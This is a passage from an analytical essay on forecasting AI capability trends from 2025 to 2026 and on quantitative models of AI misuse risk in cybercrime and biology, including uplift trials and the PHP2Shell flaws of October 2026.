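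A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do every job that takes a person two hours. The test tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. The human times also come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who knows the project.

### Why test scores mislead

Most AI trends come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored as a percentage. A percentage can't rise above 100, so steady improvement can't continue as a straight line on that scale. Log-odds are a better scale because they have no upper or lower limit. They are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If an AI's odds of answering correctly triple every six months, its log-odds rise by the same amount each time.

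| Month | Log-odds | Score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2.0% | |
| 6 | −2.8 | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| 12 | −1.7 | 15.5% | 9.7 |
| 18 | −0.6 | 35.5% | 20.0 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 62.3% | 26.8 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 20.9 |
| 36 | 2.7 | 93.7% | 10.5 |
| 42 | 3.8 | 97.8% | 4.1 |

The log-odds rise by the same 1.1 every time. But someone who saw the first gain of 3.8 points and expected every later gain to match it would predict 21% for month 30, when the true score is 83%. Someone who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. In a review of AI forecasts, including his own, Todd says one of his two main mistakes was not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

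A benchmark measures progress poorly once scores are near the maximum. Another tripling of the odds after month 42 would raise the score by only 1.5 points, and a few faulty questions could hide that gain. This is called saturation, and according to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of release. Time horizons partly avoid the problem because testers can add longer tasks without changing the unit, but they have to keep adding them. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

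Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no choice of scale can fix this. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no unit of AI capability is constant in that way. On this view, benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so "progress is accelerating" has no clear meaning. This is a fair objection to claims about capability in general, but it is weaker when the forecast is about the measured quantity itself, such as whether an agent will finish a particular 40-hour task.

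### Three things people call a jump

Some jumps come from the way testers score answers. In 2022 a team led by Jason Wei, then at Google, reported that language models gained certain abilities abruptly as they grew. Small models scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers, for instance, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain size. The team called such abilities emergent and warned that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that all-or-nothing scoring caused most of the abruptness.

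Giving credit only for fully correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rises mostly became smooth.

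Both sides were partly right. Malware that is 90% correct but doesn't run is useless to a criminal, so a smooth gain in skill can still produce a sudden gain in danger. This was encouraging for forecasters, since they could track skill and work out when it would cross the threshold.

A change of slope is different, because progress really does speed up and stays faster. In a real break, progress jumps well above the earlier trend all at once. The two are very hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a horizon has been doubling every seven months and a new model's horizon is four times what the trend predicted. That could be a one-off gain worth 14 months of progress, or the doubling time could have dropped to four months about 19 months earlier, unnoticed. The next few models would settle it, because they would follow a line parallel to the old one after a one-off gain but keep pulling away from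 the old line after a change of slope.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic opened its internal records, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph and found that a sudden gain with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted the points well. METR had ruled out a one-off gain as the whole explanation, but a combination of a one-off gain and a faster trend is hard to exclude with so few models.

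The clearest candidate for a real break in a measured trend is the length of task that models can do without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares a forecast of this length with the outcome. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by September 2026, probably managed 15 to 40 minutes. The model scored close to the top of the test, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be more than a year ahead of the forecast.

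### The record in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, many people thought AI progress might be stalling. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI judged their median forecasts mostly good, except on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Later forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, did worse, both on a set of hard programming problems (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*) and on METR's 80% horizon (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

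| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
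| OpenAI's and Anthropic's joint yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The good result on FrontierMath needs a qualification because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score on the benchmark from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the answers given before the announcement from those given after. Among the earlier answers, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. The LiveCodeBench score of 33% is also less reliable than it looks, because it represents five problems out of 15.

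The forecast of METR's horizon shows how the panel went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was exactly the experts' median. With a doubling time of four months, it would reach 6.3 hours, close to Todd's prediction of 6. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their answer matched the pre-2024 trend, even though METR had published the faster one three months earlier.

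Choosing the faster trend was less obvious at the time than it looks now. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), a post by a forecaster who accepted the faster rate, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The forecaster expected this because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep multiplying it for long. By November 2026 the slowdown had not come. METR published an update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

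Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A straight line through the raw scores from late 2024 (2%) and late 2025 would have predicted about 67%, and a straight line in log-odds would have predicted 89%. Starting the log-odds line at o3's 24% instead would have given only 55%. Extrapolating in log-odds helped, but the forecast's accuracy also depended on a lucky choice of starting point.

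### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

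People had much more evidence by the summer of 2026, but it hardly changed their forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters then gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. An unreleased model produced the proof, and the company also published a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Williams's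 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

OpenAI was surprised when its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the six open problems they tried, in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium Problems. It also cited a "step change" in its internal model's performance, as quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). The solution took about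 88 hours.

Solving a famous problem is all-or-nothing, like getting all five digits right, so steady improvement can cause it, and the surprise doesn't prove that mathematical ability itself jumped. FrontierMath scores had been rising fast for nine months, faster than Todd had expected. He had also thought there might be a larger gap between hard questions with known answers and questions that need a new idea, and nobody had a curve relating performance on one to performance on the other.

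The usual trends also leave out spending. OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents at once on the open problems and spent millions of dollars on computing, whereas METR limits how much text an agent may produce on each task. A trend measured under a fixed budget may not show what a company can achieve by spending a thousand times as much.

### Trend followers, experts and company leaders

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well by expecting what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

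Company leaders do not necessarily have the best method. They benefit from optimism whatever the evidence, and optimistic forecasts look accurate in any period when progress speeds up. They also see models months before the public does, which is a real advantage for short-term forecasts. Trend followers had no such access, yet those who used the trend since 2024 did about as well as anyone. Those who used the six-year average, or a rate between the two as Todd did in early 2025, did worse.

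On the economy the cautious forecasters were right. Most expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

### Predicting a break from its cause

A trend curve doesn't explain what would cause a jump, so some researchers model a mechanism that could produce one. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI that speeds up AI research would lead to better AI, which would speed up the research further. Forecasters began to take this possibility much more seriously in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR put progress at 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase.

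Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must work for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods, and faster research speeds up only the methods. If methods normally supply a share *s* of progress, they must advance (1 + *s*)/*s* times as fast as usual, which is 3 times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if *s* is two thirds.

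Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. To go 3 times as fast with the same computing power, a company would need 9 times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. Staff there informally report a factor of 12.

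Such models depend on three parameters, including how much a better model speeds up research labour and how much experiments matter compared with labour. In Cotra's calculation, which gives labour a weight of 0.5, methods need about 6 times as much labour to advance 2.5 times as fast. They would need under 4 times as much if the weight were 0.7, and 21 times as much if it were 0.3.

The most important parameter is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI methods also doubles the research that AI can do, and that the first doubling takes six months. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next ones take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.5, and progress grows without limit within two years unless something outside the model stops it. If each needs 3 times as much work, the next ones take 9 months, then 13.5, and progress slows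 down. The threshold between the two outcomes is a factor of 2, and nobody has measured the real factor accurately enough to be sure which side it is on.

The best-known model of this kind, from some of the people behind *AI 2027*, underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's findings that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4% chance of reaching this speedup by November. The group has not settled on an explanation. All of its members now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will be good enough at research that a company would prefer it to its whole human research staff. Simple extrapolations that ignore the feedback gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028,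 so the conclusion doesn't rest on the model alone.

The case for 2027 rests heavily on one study that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, the case is much weaker.

### Is real work speeding up as fast?

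The feedback also depends on AI doing real research, which is messier than any benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizon Naam infers from benchmarks was 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

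Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff give an AI are impossible as stated, no model can succeed 80% of the time, however short the tasks are. Naam discusses this explanation, as well as the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion as Naam's. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

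Yet newer models do help people with some research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two Anthropic models to help them make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. But this was a single task with an easily measured result, the kind AI does best. If people still have to choose what to work on, that could become the bottleneck that stops the feedback, and a trend in programming tasks would not show it.

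### Do forecasters have a special problem with AI?

Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work in every other field seem to fail there, but he also reports that some experts see no special problem. They may be right, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. The misses are also correlated, because nearly all these questions depend on how fast AI improves, and one unexpectedly fast year makes those forecasts too low at once.

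The survey for 2025 supports them, with medians close to the outcome on most benchmarks. An older survey, from 2016, does too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews what AI researchers predicted in it about 32 milestones and finds that, overall, they got the pace "just right".

One fast year can't explain all of these errors, though. If forecasters had only been unlucky, they should have overestimated progress in some years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. The survey for 2025 was right or too low on the benchmarks in the table, and the LEAP forecasts for 2026 were too low again.

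The problem seems real, but it doesn't make AI unpredictable in general. Forecasters did well on the economy and badly on what the best models can do. Two of their errors were ordinary: they relied on an outdated slope and assumed percentages would rise in a straight line. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both. The failure on mathematics is more worrying, because forecasters could not have learned from a corrected slope which benchmark score meant that AI was ready to solve a famous problem.

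### How much warning did anyone get?

Trend extrapolation gave useful warning of progress that followed the trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) forecast that agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years. On METR's software tasks, agents reached that length in about 20 months. Starting from the one-hour horizon agents had in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have put week-long tasks in April 2028, and a four-month doubling time in December 2026.

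The slope changed around 2024, but the change was visible only in hindsight. METR raised it as a possibility in March 2025, based on six models, and confirmed it in January 2026. A planner who waited for confirmation would have acted about two years late, after the horizon had grown many times over.

*AI 2027* described AI speeding up AI research about a year and a half before METR measured it at Anthropic, and its predicted date for this degree of speed-up was only five months too late. It gave good warning of the mechanism, but the same team's model later put a very low probability on such an early date.

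The mathematics came with almost no warning. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a breakthrough in mid-August, and rumours reached OpenAI about two weeks later. Outsiders learned of the first solution when OpenAI published it.

Planners can still use the trend if they consider more than one doubling time. Agents that can do a week's work need two more doublings to do a month's. They would get there around the end of June 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in January 2028 if each takes seven. An agency that needs a year to prepare would be ready in time only if the slower trend returned.

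## Which methods work for misuse?

Risk models work for misuse because they combine estimates that analysts can make one at a time, such as how many criminals will use an AI agent, whom they will attack and how much they will steal. A trend in AI capability can't provide these estimates, though it can show roughly when an agent will be able to break into a well-defended network. Analysts can estimate the parts separately because every attack has an attacker, a target and a series of steps that must all succeed. For cybercrime, they can also use years of recorded losses.

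### Building a risk model in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The method calculates the yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from each success.

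1. *Choose scenarios.* Nobody can model every possible attack, so the analysts sort attacks by attacker, target and route, and pick a representative set.
2. *Build a model of each one.* They list the steps the attacker has to complete.
3. *Set a baseline.* They estimate the four quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. *Choose indicators.* They pick measurements of AI ability that bear on those quantities, such as the score on a hacking benchmark.
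5. *Estimate the uplift.* Experts, working through the IDEA protocol, judge how each quantity would change if AI reached a given score.
6. *Simulate the total.* The experts give ranges, so a computer draws a value at random from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses.

The result is a claim such as "this kind of attack has a 10% chance of costing more than $1 billion next year", which a regulator can compare with a limit. American aviation rules set such a limit by requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on a model's capabilities instead. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability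 score is only an input to a risk estimate.

Numbers also make errors easier to find. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses hardly change, the modellers know something is wrong. But few recorded losses can yet be traced to AI, so nobody can check such models thoroughly. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, which have no attacker and no clear sequence of steps.

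### When the steps depend on one another

Several modest effects of AI can combine to produce a large increase in successful attacks. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%. If the steps are independent, 5% of attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25), so 1,000 attempts a year produce 50 successes. If AI raises each rate by a fifth, to 60%, 48% and 30%, the overall rate rises by 73% to 8.64%, because 1.2<sup>3</sup> is 1.728. If AI also leads to a fifth more attempts, 1,200 attempts produce about 104 successes, roughly twice the baseline.

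The steps are rarely independent, because an attacker who is good at the first is probably good at the others. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at the three steps 80%, 70% and 45% of the time, while the unskilled half succeed 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 25%, but 12.65% of attempts succeed, instead of the 5% expected if the steps were independent.

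AI's effect then depends on who it helps. In every row of this table, AI raises the *average* success rate at each step by a fifth.

| Case | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 5.0% | 8.6% | 73% |
| Mixed skill, AI helps everyone in proportion | 12.7% | 21.9% | 73% |
| Mixed skill, AI helps only the unskilled | 12.7% | 13.4% | 6% |
| Mixed skill, AI helps only the skilled | 12.7% | 23.7% | 87% |

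In the third row, AI makes unskilled attackers nearly 16 times as likely to succeed, but they succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts without it, so total successes barely rise. An analyst who knew only the average improvement at each step could not tell a 6% increase from an 87% one. The effect of extra attempts also depends on who makes them. If AI mainly attracts beginners, a fifth more attempts will produce much less than a fifth more successes.

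### What Bayesian networks add

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from causes to effects. Each quantity has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. In the example, an arrow would run from the attacker's skill to each of the three steps, and the network would give the correct total of 12.65%.

A network can also work backwards from evidence. If defenders see that an attacker has completed the first two steps, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 97%, and the chance that the third step succeeds rises from 25% to 44%. Multiplying averages would leave the third step's chance at 25%.

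A network requires a lot of information. A yes-or-no step with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts have to guess most of them. Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts and that large networks require heavy computation. Touzet and colleagues also discuss copulas, statistical tools for modeling separately estimated quantities that tend to be high or low together, without specifying why they do.

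Jackson and colleagues compare scenario-based estimation with Bayesian networks as separate proposals, but analysts can combine them, as SaferAI's own cyber study does. A simple chain of steps is easier for an outsider to check than a network, and it is probably good enough when the steps are nearly independent or when one step is so hard that it largely determines the result.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

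In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six steps to nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption. They broke the attacks down with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and took the baseline from intelligence on past attacks and from expert review. In two rounds, nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one scenario. To cover all nine kinds of attack, the researchers also used language models in the role of experts.

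In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two hacking benchmarks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. AI affected all four quantities, so attacks became more numerous and more effective. Of 14 tactics, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.

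These findings summarise estimates by experts and language models of what a benchmark score means for criminals, and nobody observed the extra attacks. The experts disagreed most about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower and more certain than the people's, especially for very capable AI. Only one scenario had a full human panel, so the models' estimates for the other scenarios could not be checked against a full panel's.

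The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons are more useful because they show a security team which tactics to defend against first and a tester where a new benchmark would remove the most uncertainty. But AI has advanced a great deal since 2025, and a model tied to two benchmarks can't measure progress once AI solves every task in them.

### How fast will cybercrime losses grow?

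Forecasters can also predict the total without forecasting each step. In the ninth wave of LEAP, in mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much money victims would report losing to cyber-enabled crime. Losses reported to the FBI had doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, growing about 27% a year. The table compares the experts' median forecasts with what losses would be if that growth continued.

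| Year | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | Growth since 2022 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The panel's forecast for 2031 is 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, which shows how much the panel expects AI progress to matter. Many respondents expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase fraud.

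The experts' figures also imply that growth in losses will slow. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, losses would grow by only 12% a year between 2028 and 2031, less than half the recent rate. Defenders with better AI could slow the growth, and losses can't keep growing at 27% a year forever. But the same panel was too cautious about AI benchmarks and may have been too cautious here, though it did give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

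The FBI publishes a new total every year, so forecasters will get feedback soon, but it will be imperfect. Some victims never report their losses, and the total includes scams that involve no AI. The two scenarios also describe AI progress up to 2030, so when the figure for 2026 arrives, nobody will know for certain which forecast to score.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

Biological attacks have no yearly total to extrapolate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that used conditional forecasts instead. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' medians.

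| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thought two kinds of safeguards would together undo most of the added risk. AI companies would keep their strongest models off the open internet and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen their customers and orders.

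The experts estimated a slightly lower risk from an AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus than from an AI that does well on a test, although the first sounds much worse. They may have taken the test score as a sign of other abilities, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025.

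Taken literally, the study implied that the estimate for 2028 should now rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters later in 2025, their median for a similar event was again 0.3%. Either forecasters had decided that the test was a poor sign of danger, or their conditional forecasts had never described how they would react to the news. The second possibility is a problem for any risk model that relies on experts' estimates of what a future benchmark score would mean.

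### Measuring uplift directly

Red-team exercises and controlled trials can replace some of these guesses with measurements. A red team may discover that a kind of misuse is possible. In a controlled trial, researchers give AI to one group but not to another and compare the results. This gives an estimate of uplift that an analyst can put into a risk model.

Some exercises combine the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists one from 2024 in which 15 red teams worked with or without AI, and AI made no significant difference. Two tests from 2026, on written and computer tasks, found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices answered biology questions or did computing tasks, and those with AI were about four times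 as accurate as those without. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on written plans. Those who used its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable.

Laboratory work is the harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

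That difference is four people against five, which is weak evidence by itself. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably. AI users did get further through almost every stage, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a likely benefit of about 1.4 times, though it did not rule out no benefit.

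The 77 forecasters predicted the result before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasters' median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

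The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard routine techniques are for a beginner. Superforecasters came closest but still expected AI to double the success rate. Few people changed their views much after learning the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These respondents expected a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to find a 7% success rate among AI users.

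That forecast may be too low. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. They found that only 29 AI users had used both the right materials and the right method for one task, often because the AI had given bad advice. Twelve finished the task, so the success rate at the practical stage was up to 41%. The original analysis had suggested that 56 chose the right materials, which made the success rate look about half as high and poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the AI's advice.

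This is good evidence that the trial's result is out of date, but it doesn't establish how much a novice would gain today. The 29 who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work than the rest. Only a new trial can measure the current gain. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). AI companies released four leading models while it was running. The co-author proposes two such trials a year and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training.

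The trial also tested only novices. In the worked example, helping unskilled attackers increased successful attacks by 6%, while helping skilled ones increased them by 87%. If biology is at all similar, the larger danger comes from helping people who already have some training, and no laboratory trial of comparable size has tested them.

### What the measurements miss

Attackers adapt, but a risk model's list of steps stays fixed until somebody revises it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compares how well AI systems exploit and repair flaws in five software environments. Whether they were better at exploiting or repairing flaws depended on the environment, the AI system and the type of flaw. No single number can therefore describe AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence, and attackers can choose to attack where the balance favours them. Wargames can reveal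 some of the ways attackers would adapt, but not how often they would do so.

Many incidents also stay hidden. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. The public knows this because Anthropic could see the conversations and chose to disclose the case. If someone had done the same with a model running on their own computer, there would probably be no record for an analyst to count.

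Third, the baseline without AI is disappearing. Active Site had to block AI on the control group's laptops and network, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported using it occasionally. Nobody can block criminals' access in this way, so analysts of cybercrime have to take their baseline from the years before AI was common. That baseline is becoming a less reliable guide to how criminals would behave today without AI.

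### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The gap between capability and harm was especially clear in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit raised a serious flaw in PHP in 2024, but the developers could not agree on a fix, partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help turn this flaw and a related one into working attacks, known as PHP2Shell.

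The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes on 21 October and told everyone to update immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the announcement. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that attempts multiplied soon after the fixes came out.

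No disaster followed when AI helped to build a working attack that threatened more than two thirds of websites, though an analyst who knew only those two facts would have predicted one. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the position in late October. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) admits to having expected a wave of hacks and gives two main reasons why it didn't happen. The maintainers had quietly supplied fixes to the largest hosting companies in advance, and the flaws were hard to exploit. In a risk model, the early fixes reduce the number of targets, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws reduces the chance of success.

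Many servers still lacked the fixes, so the danger remained. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. In December, Irei was still asking whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

The absence of mass attacks doesn't answer that question, since the warnings may have prevented them. A better test would be to compare servers fixed on the first day with similar servers left unfixed for weeks. If attackers broke into few of the unfixed servers, the flaws were less dangerous than people feared, but if they broke into many, the emergency response probably worked.

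PHP also shows why averages from past cybercrime can mislead. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a break-in this year, so that on average ten will have one. If their risks are independent, the number will almost always be between four and 16. If they all depend on the same software and can only be broken into together, there is a 99% chance that none will be and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. Decades of ordinary losses could look the same whether or not this shared risk existed.

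### Frequent crimes and rare attacks

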